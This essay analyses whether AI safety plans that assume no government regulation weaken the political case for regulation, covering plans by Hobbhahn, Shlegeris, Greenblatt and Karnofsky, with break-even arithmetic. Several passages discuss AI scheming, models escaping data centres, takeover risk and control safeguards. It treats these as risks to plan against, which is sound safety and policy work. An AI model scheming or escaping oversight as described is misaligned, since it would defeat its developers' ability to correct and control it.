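# Do AI safety plans that assume no regulation weaken the case for regulation?

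## What it means for a safety plan to assume no regulation

An AI safety plan sets out what companies, researchers or governments should do to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Anyone writing one has to assume something about what governments will do, and some writers assume there will be few or no binding rules on AI in the years the plan covers. This no-regulation assumption tends to produce a minimal plan, which lists the least that people should do for safety when time, money and government help are scarce.

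Critics fear that lawmakers or lobbyists could cite such a plan as evidence that industry has safety handled or that regulation is hopeless. Others reply that a plan strengthens the case for regulation if it shows how little anyone can do without government. Both are claims about how publishing a plan affects the law. Each could be true of some plans but not others, and both could be false if hardly anyone in politics reads the plans.

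### The basic terms

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. All three have published a safety framework, which is a developer's own policy on what safeguards it will apply when its models reach certain capabilities. If tests showed that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the framework might require tighter security before release. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2023 many writers used "responsible scaling policy" for any document of this kind.

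A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that no law obliges a company to keep. Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, as did the promises developers made to the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit a year later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates these commitments the weakest in design of the arrangements it examines. The companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, and can revise the promise without anyone else's approval.

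Short timelines are the view that AI able to replace top human researchers will arrive within a few years. This view matters here because legislation is slow. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research treats 2027 as a plausible date and assumes no major treaty and no bigger US or UK legislation before then. Still, regulation could arrive even if timelines are short. A commenter on the post pointed to the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, as a sign of how suddenly government policy can change. Slow progress in AI also would not by itself make lawmakers willing to act.

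### Predicting, planning and accepting

"Assuming no regulation" can mean predicting that governments will not regulate AI, planning for the case in which they do not, or accepting that they should not.

A safety plan can assume no regulation without predicting it, because planning for a scenario requires only that the scenario be possible and that preparation would help. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a scenario from the difference a person's work would make in it. The value of the work depends on the product of the two. The paper applies this distinction to AI timelines, but it also applies to government action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that governments won't act. One project would cut takeover risk (the probability that AI systems seize control from humans) by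 four percentage points if governments don't act, and by nothing otherwise. A second project would cut it by one point if governments act, and by nothing otherwise. The first project reduces expected risk by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, and the second by 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The researcher should therefore choose the first project, even though they expect governments to act.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research, which works on technical safeguards, recommends something close to this. He plans separately for different levels of political will, meaning how much cost and delay companies or governments will accept to reduce AI risk.

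*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible strategies for governing AI, includes a scenario called "Light-Touch", in which the government does little to regulate AI companies. The paper calls this scenario "extremely unsafe", reports no known credible story in which it stays stable, and predicts that governments will step in as AI gains military and economic weight. It still lists practical research questions for the scenario, such as how developers could secure their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what mild interventions might ease the race between companies. Someone who read only that list might wrongly conclude that the paper expects light regulation to last, or considers it good enough when combined with diligent research.

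Other authors mix the meanings more. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, imagines an AI company where only ten employees take the risk of misaligned AI seriously. He plans for that case partly because he finds it "scarily plausible", so his plan rests partly on a prediction. But he also wants to change the situation, and the first job on his list for the ten employees is to build concrete evidence of risk and so raise political will. Readers can also mistake a recommendation for a forecast. When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called AI 2027, published a set of policy recommendations in July 2026, *Introducing Plan A* told readers that the plan was "a wish list", not a prediction.

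Full acceptance does exist, mostly outside the minimal plans. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, gives one example, the policy writer Dean Ball. It describes him as taking superintelligence fairly seriously but considering the US government so incompetent and self-serving that light regulation is safer. That is a position on what governments ought to do and can be debated as such, but it is a mistake to attribute it to every author who merely plans for government to be absent.

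### How a plan could change a law

The reassurance argument is that law is unnecessary because companies already manage the risk. For a plan to strengthen this argument, a developer must first publish a framework, or a researcher must publish a plan for developers to follow. A legislator, aide or lobbyist must then hear of it and cite it as proof that somebody is dealing with the danger. Finally, a bill that would otherwise have passed intact must fail or be weakened as a result.

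This worry dates from when the frameworks first appeared. In October 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, and a commenter warned that the public would take the name "responsible scaling" to mean that it was safe to continue. The same month Leahy and Gabe, who campaign to halt the development of human-level AI, claimed that AI companies were already citing these policies against them in conversations with politicians, investors and others. They didn't identify a specific meeting, date or lost vote. They were also asking for a complete stop, which goes far beyond most bills, so their account is some evidence that companies cite the frameworks, but it doesn't show whether this weakened or blocked any law.

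The futility argument is the claim that law would not work, or cannot come in time, whatever the risk. Here it starts when an author writes that serious legislation is unlikely before dangerous systems arrive. Someone in politics hears that even safety researchers have stopped expecting a law and cites this as an expert's concession, and lawmakers put their effort elsewhere. The pattern is much older than AI, and the economist Albert Hirschman named it in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). In a passage that *Reactionary rhetoric* reproduces, he wrote that, on the futility thesis, attempts at social change fail to "make a dent". He also discussed two other common objections, which The New York Review of Books describes as the claims that reform will make the problem worse or will endanger hard-won gains. Someone who says that a safety law would drive AI development to a laxer country is arguing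 that reform will make the problem worse, and needs different evidence from someone who says the law would come too late.

Spotting the pattern does not refute the argument, because a particular bill may really be useless. But if enough people believe that law cannot come in time, nobody drafts the law and the belief comes true.

The exposure argument holds that showing how little a voluntary plan achieves strengthens the case for law. If an author admits a plan's limits, or a critic measures what a company's framework leaves undone, lawmakers can cite the gap as a reason why companies cannot manage alone, and then pass or strengthen a law. Christiano's support for voluntary policies relied on a similar expectation. He wrote that they were no substitute for regulation, but that he expected them to make regulation easier, and that criticism of them could help persuade policymakers to demand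 more. He added that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

*Beyond Training* (2026) provides material for the exposure argument. It studies controls that apply when a model runs rather than when a company trains it, and rates them under four governance scenarios. Industry self-regulation comes out weakest, with only one of its twenty ratings a "Lever", the top grade. That rating goes to monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Three controls are blocked altogether because they need a trusted outside verifier, which pure self-regulation lacks. These ratings are the authors' judgements about mechanisms, and lawmakers would still have to hear of them and use them.

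The same safety plan can therefore reassure readers about the absence of regulation or expose the risks of having none, depending largely on whether people who cite the plan repeat its caveats along with its proposals. A warning in the fortieth paragraph of a forum post is easy to leave out.

### What evidence each step needs

It is easy to establish that a company published a safety framework, but it also matters which version was current, because companies revise them and a lobbyist may be quoting a promise that has since been removed.

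Policymakers may not pay attention to a safety plan. The head of CeSIA estimates in *The current bottleneck is political will* that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums fall below the lowest level on his scale of engagement with the risk. By his count, only 40 sitting members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by July 2026. His organisation does advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his views for that reason. A commenter in an *AI 2040 Plan A thread* about the AI Futures Project's recommendations wondered who such documents were for when politicians neither know nor care about some of the ideas in them. Hearing transcripts, letters to legislators and registers of meetings can show that a plan reached policymakers, but a plan's absence from these records is weaker evidence that it didn't, since a lobbyist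 can use it in a private conversation that leaves no record.

To show that someone cited the plan, we need to know who mentioned it, exactly what they said, to whom, and in support of what. These details distinguish a passing mention in a briefing from a stated reason for a vote.

The hardest step to show is that a plan changed the decision. A measure can appear in an official document without becoming a requirement. The CeSIA article gives the example of DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check what customers request. The US government's AI Action Plan mentioned screening, but it was still not mandatory a year later. Similarly, in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, a reader who wanted to support the AI Futures Project's recommendations had to ask whether any bill existed to carry them out. Good evidence of an effect would be a veto message that cites the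 plan as a reason, an amendment that copies its terms, or votes that changed after someone raised it. Survey experiments can test whether the presence of a weaker measure reduces support for a stronger one, an effect called crowding out, but mostly among ordinary respondents rather than legislators.

### Effort that goes elsewhere

A plan might also make regulation less likely without any lawmaker hearing of it, because researchers who take government inaction as given may stop working to change it. The commenter who brought up the Patriot Act under Hobbhahn's post thought the assumption reasonable but objected that it left out much of the work that could get the US government involved or make its involvement useful, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials. The head of CeSIA objects more broadly that planning by levels of political will treats political will as "a fixed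 variable rather than a strategic lever".

He supports his case with a 2025 estimate by Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, which put US AI governance at roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate (202.5 full-time posts against 55.75). That may well be a poor balance, but the estimate does not show that plans caused it. The CeSIA article offers other causes, namely that research has higher status and funders see it as safer. Many technical researchers would presumably be reluctant to lobby in any case. To establish the effect, we would want funders or researchers who say that a plan changed what they funded or worked on, or staffing figures from before and after a plan appeared.

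### Who writes the plans

Minimal plans mostly come from independent researchers, while safety frameworks come from developers, and this affects how politicians can use them. A framework describes what a company has promised to do, so the company's lobbyist can present it as current practice. An independent researcher's plan is advice to other people and doesn't show whether anyone has followed it, so it is of little use for reassurance. It may support the futility argument well, because a safety researcher who doubts that regulation will come has no obvious commercial reason to say so. For the same reason, an outsider's list of gaps carries weight in the exposure argument.

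Independence is also a matter of degree. Holden Karnofsky, who spent part of 2023 helping to get responsible scaling policies adopted, opened *We're Not Ready* by disclosing that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties don't make his arguments worse, but a legislator who hears him praise the policies should know about them.

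Companies also have easier access to policymakers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, according to the CeSIA article. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

### Four questions for any plan

Four questions help to keep documented effects apart from feared or hoped-for ones:

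1. What does the author assume about government, and is that a prediction, a case to plan for, or a view of what governments should do?
2. What does the author say about the plan's own limits?
3. Who cited the plan, and for what purpose?
4. Did the citation change anything?

Readers can usually answer the first two questions from the text of the plan. Answering the third requires searching testimony, letters and speeches. The fourth requires judging what would have happened otherwise, often with little evidence. For example, a legislator who praises a company's framework while voting against a bill might have voted against it anyway.

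## Marius Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan

Marius Hobbhahn posted *What's the short timeline plan?* on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. He heads Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, but he wrote the post in a personal capacity and called it "low-effort". He imagines an AI company that fully believes it will build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human expert can) by 2027. The company asks him for a plan and promises to carry it out if this delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn wanted to be able to give such a company the best possible answer.

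Real companies may be less cooperative than this one. The question is only what to advise a company when there is very little time, not how to get it to take the advice. Hobbhahn's median guess was that in 2027 AI would become able to replace a top researcher at an AI company, but he thought people should have a plan even if they put the chance of this only a little above 10%.

### What Hobbhahn assumed about government

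Hobbhahn called his assumptions conservative, meaning he didn't want the plan to depend on good luck. He assumed researchers would make no major breakthroughs and would have to work with better versions of the tools they already had. He also assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing, and that there would be no major international treaty and no major legislation in the US or UK.

Hobbhahn's premise leaves room for some regulation. He allowed that governments might make some voluntary commitments mandatory and might require third-party audits. A law requiring frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks and pay for an outside audit would arguably fit within his assumptions. A lobbyist who cited the post as an expert's admission that no AI law is coming would misrepresent it.

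Hobbhahn planned for a government that does little to regulate AI companies but a good deal to protect them. His default scenario has only one or a few AGI projects, almost certainly in the US, and the US government and military make it a clear priority to guard them against physical and cyber attack. He also hoped for other conditions that he didn't plan on, including no war that derails the project, no sabotage by other governments, and "sufficiently good international AI governance".

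### Two minimum goals

Hobbhahn named two goals that people must achieve at a minimum, because he expected catastrophe by default if they failed at either.

The first is to keep the model weights and the company's algorithmic secrets secure. Hobbhahn asked for at least level 4 on a RAND report's security scale by the time AI can replace a top researcher. One commenter objected that level 4 would not stop the most capable states if stealing the weights were a top priority for them. The commenter also thought that companies almost certainly couldn't reach level 5 by themselves within two or three years, and suggested heavy government investment as one way to reach it. Hobbhahn agreed that developers probably couldn't meet every level 5 requirement in that time, and thought they would have to prioritise. If the commenter is right, a company could meet Hobbhahn's goal and still have its weights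 stolen by one of the most capable states.

The second goal is that the first AI to greatly speed up research, for example tenfold, isn't successfully scheming. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hobbhahn defined scheming as AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers don't want them to pursue.

A company that achieved both goals would have a capable AI that it could trust and that nobody had stolen. It could then use this AI for safety research. Hobbhahn imagined the AI doing a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and the results would help keep the next, more capable system safe.

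The plan includes little about what everyone else does in the meantime. One commenter noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing any weights. The commenter asked how Hobbhahn would stop someone else from building an unsafe AI in a similarly short time. Another commenter thought that humanity would survive the spread of AGI only if some government or coalition chose to limit it. Safety research inside one company can't stop other developers or limit the spread of AGI, and it is hard to see who could without government.

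### Two layers of measures

Hobbhahn sorted his measures into two layers and considered the first absolutely required. In this layer, developers should keep a model's written reasoning readable and true to the reasons for its actions, and monitor both the reasoning and the actions. They should also have safeguards that work even if the model is scheming, a much better understanding of how scheming arises, thorough tests of their models, and strong physical and cyber security.

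The second layer contains measures he thought important but less urgent. Developers should improve the training methods they already use, continue basic research, explain the reasoning behind their safety plans, and build a culture that puts safety first. He said a great plan would also have a third, fourth and fifth layer, which he left out.

Most of this is work for companies and research groups. The main exception is in testing, where Hobbhahn wanted researchers to turn some of their findings into demonstrations that policymakers and their constituents would intuitively understand. He thought a good demonstration could make a danger that seemed theoretical and distant feel real and urgent.

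### What Hobbhahn said about the plan's limits

Hobbhahn did not think his suggestions were "anywhere near sufficient". He compared the plan to asking a car maker to at least add brakes, without even considering airbags or seatbelts. He also said it had almost no theoretical grounding and was inconsistent in several ways.

In one of his examples of inconsistency, he wanted developers to accept roughly double the cost in normal applications, and up to five times in high-stakes ones, if that made a model's reasoning easier to understand. But a company that won't wait more than three months may not be willing to pay this either. Without regulation, the plan depends on the company accepting a cost that its rivals may avoid. A law that imposed the same cost on every developer would remove much of the competitive reason to refuse.

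A legislator could quote Hobbhahn's verdict that the plan is insufficient, which makes the post useful for the exposure argument, but the post doesn't estimate how much risk would remain. Hobbhahn said that a better version would state how much risk to expect and how much the developer was willing to spend or sacrifice for safety, and would then estimate how far the measures reduce the risk.

Hobbhahn also overstated one warning. He wrote that any plan lacking part of the first layer would very likely have catastrophically bad results. A commenter who broadly liked the plan replied that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to keep the first such AI from scheming successfully, even without a second line of defence. Hobbhahn accepted the point and said it would be more accurate to claim that leaving something out would mean taking more risk than humanity should.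 Anyone who cites the post to argue for a law should use this weaker claim.

### The request that companies publish their plans

Hobbhahn wanted AI companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out secret information, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. He thought safety frameworks had been a great step in this direction but were not detailed enough. He wanted companies to explain their plans first to their own decision-makers, then to outside experts, and finally to the public. He expected worries about public relations to keep companies from telling the public as much as they should.

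Officials who read a published plan closely might find gaps that justify a law. Hobbhahn expected public criticism of the frameworks to be highly beneficial overall, even though some of it was inaccurate or unhelpful. He was judging criticism in general and didn't claim that officials had acted on it.

One commenter thought that keeping a model's reasoning readable to humans was the most important measure in the plan, and simple enough that it "might make it into regulation".

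### Akash's objection

The commenter who cited the Patriot Act, and who objected that the plan leaves out work on getting the US government usefully involved, posts under the name Akash. Akash said the comment wasn't really a critique, but suggested describing the post more narrowly, as a plan for the case in which governments stay out and technical tools are the main ones available. Someone could write another plan for the case in which technical tools aren't enough and the government has to provide oversight, curb the race and improve security. It might include:

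- demonstrations of dangerous capabilities;
- explanations of misalignment risk to senior policymakers, by people who are well suited to the task and have practised answering counterarguments;
- plans for what the trailing companies should do if one developer gets far ahead, such as merging with it or making a joint and costly push for governments to take the risk seriously;
- emergency preparedness, so that governments can detect urgent risks and respond to them;
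- proposals to have ready if governments become much more concerned, such as a Manhattan Project or a CERN for AI, and ways to verify that developers or countries follow the rules.

Hobbhahn had already included the first of these, but the other four have no real counterpart in his plan.

The omission can change which project a planner chooses. In a variation on the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose there is still a 30% chance that governments won't act, and that takeover risk is 40% if they don't act and 25% if they do. A political project that cut the chance of inaction from 30% to 20% would reduce expected risk by 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 percentage points. A technical project that reduced risk by four points, but only if governments stayed out, would again reduce expected risk by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. The political project is better, but a planner who treats government inaction as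 certain would never consider it. If officials were harder to move and the same project cut the chance of inaction by only five points, it would reduce expected risk by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points, and the technical project would be better.

A lot depends on how easily anyone can persuade the US government to act, and Akash thought we should be very uncertain about this. A new administration was about to take office, and President Trump was harder to predict than most presidents. Nobody knew whether AI would cause real-world incidents or how compelling the demonstrations would be. Many people had failed to foresee how much ChatGPT would increase the government's involvement. The government had also become interested in other national security issues quite suddenly, as with the TikTok ban. These are good reasons not to assume inaction, but they aren't all reasons to expect regulation, since an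 unpredictable president may also repeal rules suddenly.

The blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions* gives a similarly mixed picture of a later House hearing. Most of the talk was about the need for democratic AI to beat authoritarian rivals, but the writer also heard some excellent questions and saw signs of growing awareness. This is some evidence that lawmakers' views can change, though asking good questions is much easier than passing a bill.

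Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see a more detailed post on this. Writing his own had helped him to prioritise, and he thought a similar post with governance as the main lever might show what to prioritise there. He didn't insist that the US government would stay out. The AI Futures Project later published a governance-led plan, and *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan's linchpin as a joint regulatory regime with China.

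Another written plan would answer only part of Akash's objection, because somebody also has to brief the officials. *The current bottleneck is political will* makes the related point that people who want AI regulation can't be short of ideas, because they aren't applying basic best practices for winning over policymakers.

In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hobbhahn worried that competition between companies, AI systems with their own agendas, international relations and domestic politics would all "heat up and explode at the same time". That scenario includes governments, but it gives little reason to expect careful lawmaking.

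### Barnett's argument that society would respond

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that it was already a mistake to expect society to ignore AI risk. He called this "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", and one of his examples was an earlier post by Hobbhahn, a fictional account of the coming decades. In it, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forget such events as quickly as they forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had commented that people would react much more strongly, because the harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was becoming more powerful every year.

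Barnett thought that events had since strengthened Schubert's point. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, the UK had held an AI safety summit, Congress had held a hearing on AI risk, and many top AI scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction. All this had happened while AI was still relatively harmless and its economic effects were tiny. Barnett expected capabilities to grow visibly over years, which would give governments time to learn about the risks and tighten the rules. He gave a 60–90% chance that the US would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

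He concluded that people concerned about AI should focus on making regulation good and worry less about whether it happens. As a warning, he cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when the copying infringed no copyright. Some people think this discouraged cryptography research and made computer systems less secure.

Barnett's forecast and the premise of Hobbhahn's plan could both be right. AI might be able to replace top researchers in 2027, and good regulation might arrive in 2034, seven years too late. Most of Barnett's evidence also concerned attention to AI risk, and an open letter or a summit doesn't oblige a company to do anything. The executive order did impose some duties, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month Hobbhahn published his plan. Barnett's argument is much stronger against the earlier story, because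 the public is far less likely to ignore a deadly engineered virus than Congress is to pass no major law within three years.

His advice also carries a risk, because people may stop pushing for regulation if they think it will happen by default, just as they may if they think it is hopeless.

### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky made a different pessimistic assumption in *Success without dignity*. He imagined a "minimal-dignity" future in which the communities and research fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI essentially stop growing in size and influence and produce no highly surprising insights. He thought humanity would still have a more than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover. His assumption is about the safety field, not governments, though a field that gains no influence would presumably struggle to get laws passed.

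Karnofsky thought that once people have AI at about human level that does what they intend, it might help produce a decisive demonstration of danger and a successful campaign to persuade policymakers, who would then set up a strict system of standards and monitoring. He also insisted that his estimate of survival odds, a little over 10%, was "not meant to make anyone relax". Even without that warning, such low odds would do little to support the reassurance argument.

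Karnofsky followed this with *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* in 2023. He preferred "playbook" because the word "plan" suggests that we will definitely fail unless several things go right. He wanted a set of measures that each help a little if they succeed a little, even when people neglect the others. The four measures were alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security.

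He explains how voluntary standards could lead to law. The process starts with an imperfect standard. For example, a company whose AI seems able to copy itself and survive on its own in the wild must not deploy it, or significantly scale up, without strong evidence that it is secure and aligned. Several leading companies sign up, perhaps because they expect regulation anyway and hope to win acceptance for an approach they can start practising now. Companies that refuse find it harder to attract talent and customers. People build careers in writing the standards, designing the tests and auditing the companies. When the government decides to regulate, it hires these people and copies their frameworks.

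In this story voluntary measures make regulation easier, whereas in the reassurance argument they make it seem unnecessary. Karnofsky's main support for the story was his impression that governments generally prefer to copy what already works. The story also leaves out why the government decides to regulate, and a reassured legislator might decide not to. Companies that helped write the standard might also end up with a law that suits them too well.

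In a comment that Karnofsky quoted and found reasonable, Carl Shulman pointed out a limit to what such a law could achieve. If effective computing power for AI (which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) grows fourfold each year, it grows sixteenfold in two. A developer who evades the rules with a sixteenth of the resources would then reach today's level of danger in two years, and sooner if growth is faster. Regulation that slows developers down would therefore mainly give people more time to find a lasting solution, perhaps 3, 6 or 12 months. Shulman thought that these months were worth having. Hobbhahn's hypothetical company would accept a delay of only three months, so a law that imposed a twelve-month delay would give safety researchers four times as long.

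### Who has used Hobbhahn's plan

Web searches turn up no lawmaker, lobbyist or official who has cited *What's the short timeline plan?*. The post's page lists about two dozen posts and comments that link to it, all on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. One announced a contest for better AGI safety plans in July 2025. Hobbhahn had called for such a prize in his post and discussed in the comments how to run it, so he may well have helped bring the contest about. Another listed technical safety research that the funder Open Philanthropy wanted to support. This suggests somebody at a large funder had read the post, but it doesn't show that the post drew money away from policy work.

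The post is therefore not a documented case of a minimal plan helping to defeat or pass a law, and its influence seems to have stayed within the field. This is only weak evidence that minimal plans are harmless, since a shorter plan or one by a more prominent author might spread more widely, and a legislative aide could have read this one without mentioning it. But a lobbyist who wants to reassure legislators has little reason to use a long technical post whose author calls the plan insufficient when the companies' own safety frameworks are available.

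## Plans ranked by political will, from Plan E to AI 2040

Hobbhahn's imaginary company took the danger of AI seriously enough to accept a three-month delay. In *Ten people on the inside*, also from January 2025, Buck Shlegeris plans for a company that would tolerate little inconvenience. He developed many of the ideas with Ryan Greenblatt, who later ranked five plans by the political will they need, from one for an international agreement to one for a company that makes almost no effort. With this ranking, we can ask how much a plan for low political will could reduce the chance of regulation before it did more harm than good.

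### Ten worried employees in a careless company

Shlegeris distinguishes four situations that people working on safety might face. In the best one, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AI tries fairly hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubts that developers will hold themselves to this standard when competition is strong. In the second, a reasonable developer is in too much of a hurry to be careful. In the third, an unreasonable developer is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The fourth is a war for survival, in which people would be as willing to lose to AI as to the enemy.

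The ten employees work for an unreasonable developer. Its leaders sometimes talk about the risks of AGI but don't take misalignment seriously, and perhaps scheming least of all. Like many start-ups, the company lets staff choose what they work on, so the ten have some freedom to add safety measures. But they have little influence, and can only try to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their measures have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines that they have 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also can't make colleagues' work harder, or the colleagues would soon undo them.

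Shlegeris targets this case because he finds it plausible and thinks people could do a lot to improve it. If timelines are short, he expects at least some of the competing companies to have no more political will than this. He also worried that too much safety planning assumed a responsible developer with a large lead, and wanted some of that effort to shift to worse cases.

Shlegeris says the ten employees should gather concrete evidence of risk to raise political will, add safeguards that make the AI less likely to escape, and do alignment research aimed at producing a model that people could be reasonably comfortable deferring to. How they divide their time depends on the competition. If their company is level with several others, they should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there and leave research that helps everyone to people elsewhere. If it has a clear lead, more responsible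 companies should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can import. Shlegeris expects far more worried people outside the company than inside it, and he wants those outsiders to start work now on safety techniques that a team with a tiny budget could use.

Several commenters thought Shlegeris was too optimistic about what the ten people could do. One guessed that they would get 0.3% of the computing power, not 3%, because the company would value their work less than other people's. Another thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had once promised its own team for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI had broken that promise. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to use 3% defended the figure. Ten people among about 1,000 researchers might expect 1%, but this commenter thought they could get more by proposing things the company would find reasonable anyway.

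The amount of computing power may not matter much, since the commenter who guessed 0.3% thought the ten employees could do useful safety work even with that. The commenter's bigger objection was that almost anything useful they did would affect everyone else's work, except possibly reviewing the company's internal use of its AI after the fact. A law could ease that problem, because colleagues can easily remove a safeguard that ten employees added on their own initiative, but removing one that the law requires is much riskier.

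One commenter warned that a very irresponsible company might stop employees from collecting evidence or forbid them to publish it, and another suggested whistleblowing and anonymous leaks. Evidence that stays inside the company may persuade its managers, but legislators won't see it. The part of Shlegeris's plan that would help regulation most therefore depends on employees' freedom to speak, which a law could protect.

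### Greenblatt's five plans

An AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025) describes five plans, each needing less political will than the one before and leaving less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
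| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and use it for a concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend its lead on misalignment, then hand over to AI quickly and perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside a company | Less than in Plan C | Use limited computing power to reduce risk, get research out of the AI and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Least of all | Try to increase political will |

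Handing over means letting AI systems take charge of further AI research, including making their successors safe. Plan D is close to Shlegeris's scenario. The abstract gives a takeover risk of 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but no figures for the plans in between.

Greenblatt thinks safety efforts should mainly advance Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. As in the earlier example of choosing between two projects, his reasoning depends on how likely each level of political will is and how much risk comes with it. A company is more likely to spend a few months on safety than governments are to agree on ten years of it, and good preparation could make those months much more valuable.

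This advice about where to put effort doesn't mean Greenblatt is satisfied with what companies can do alone. Nine months later he co-wrote AI 2040 with five others, and it recommends an international agreement. The head of CeSIA objected that planning by levels of political will treats that will as fixed, but at the bottom of his ranking, where there is almost none, Greenblatt advises creating more.

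The gap between 7% and 75% is useful for the exposure argument because it suggests that a lot depends on political will. But it doesn't measure what a law alone would achieve, because companies as well as governments make much more effort in Plan A than in Plan E. Both figures are also one researcher's judgement, and nobody can check them against past cases.

Plan C depends on the leading company having a lead and being willing to use it for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, informally tested both assumptions during a talk to about 100 people, some 40% of them from frontier developers. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), he asked for a show of hands on how many months ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical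 answers were three months and a third of the lead. That gives one month for safety, half the shortest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C. A show of hands is weak evidence, but many in the audience probably knew the companies well.

People also disagree about whether a handover is an acceptable goal. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know the idea is deeply unwelcome but have nothing better to offer. He thinks the alternatives are worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. He also reports that Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has warned about the risks of a handover and asked the government to find out quickly how far companies have automated their research. A plan that ends in a handover can therefore give people a reason to call for government oversight, even if its author expected none.

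### When would a plan do more harm than good?

Suppose publishing a plan for companies makes them safer but also makes strong government action less likely, because some lawmakers feel reassured or lose hope. Whether the plan is worth publishing depends on the size of the two effects.

Let q be the chance of strong government action, w the takeover risk if governments act and n the risk if they don't. Without the plan, the overall risk is

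qw + (1 − q)n.

The plan lowers n by d and lowers q by e, so the overall risk becomes

(q − e)w + (1 − q + e)(n − d).

If we set these equal and solve for e, we get the loss of political chances at which the plan breaks even:

e = (1 − q)d / (n − w − d).

The numerator is the plan's expected benefit, which occurs only if governments don't act. The denominator is the amount by which government action would still reduce risk after companies had adopted the plan.

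Suppose q = 10%, n = 45% and w = 7%. The value of w is Greenblatt's figure for Plan A, and the other two are invented. The overall risk without the plan is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 45 = 41.2%. If the plan lowers n by five points, it breaks even at e = 0.9 × 5 / 33, or 13.6 percentage points. But the chance of government action is only 10%, so the plan is worth publishing even if it eliminates any chance of government action, because the overall risk would then be 40% instead of 41.2%.

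A weaker plan can do much less political damage before it increases overall risk. If the plan lowers n by only one point (d = 1), it breaks even when it reduces the chance of government action by e = 0.9 × 1 / 37, or 2.4 points. If it reduced that chance from 10% to 7%, the overall risk would rise from 41.2% to 41.4%. With these numbers, a plan is worth publishing regardless of its political effects only if it lowers n by more than q(n − w) = 3.8 points.

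The answer also depends on how likely governments were to act anyway. If q is 50%, a plan that lowers n by five points breaks even at a loss of 7.6 points rather than 13.6. People who think regulation is likely therefore have more reason to worry about the political effects of minimal plans than people who think it is very unlikely. This may explain part of the disagreement between critics and defenders of such plans.

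Greenblatt's 7% may also be too optimistic about what governments would achieve in practice. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presented Paul Christiano's lectures to a wider audience. In them, he put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. The first estimate is close to the 45% above, although companies might choose to be more careful than in that scenario even without a law. Suppose that n is 50% and w is 30%, with q still at 10%. A plan that lowers n by one point then breaks even at a loss of 4.7 points in q instead of 2.4, because discouraging regulation does less harm if regulation would achieve less.

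### If the plan makes regulation more likely

The exposure argument implies that e can be negative. A plan that raises the chance of government action has two benefits and no break-even point. With the original numbers, if a plan lowers n by one point and raises q from 10% to 12%, the overall risk falls from 41.2% to 39.6%. About 0.9 points of this reduction come from the safeguards and about 0.7 from the higher chance of government action.

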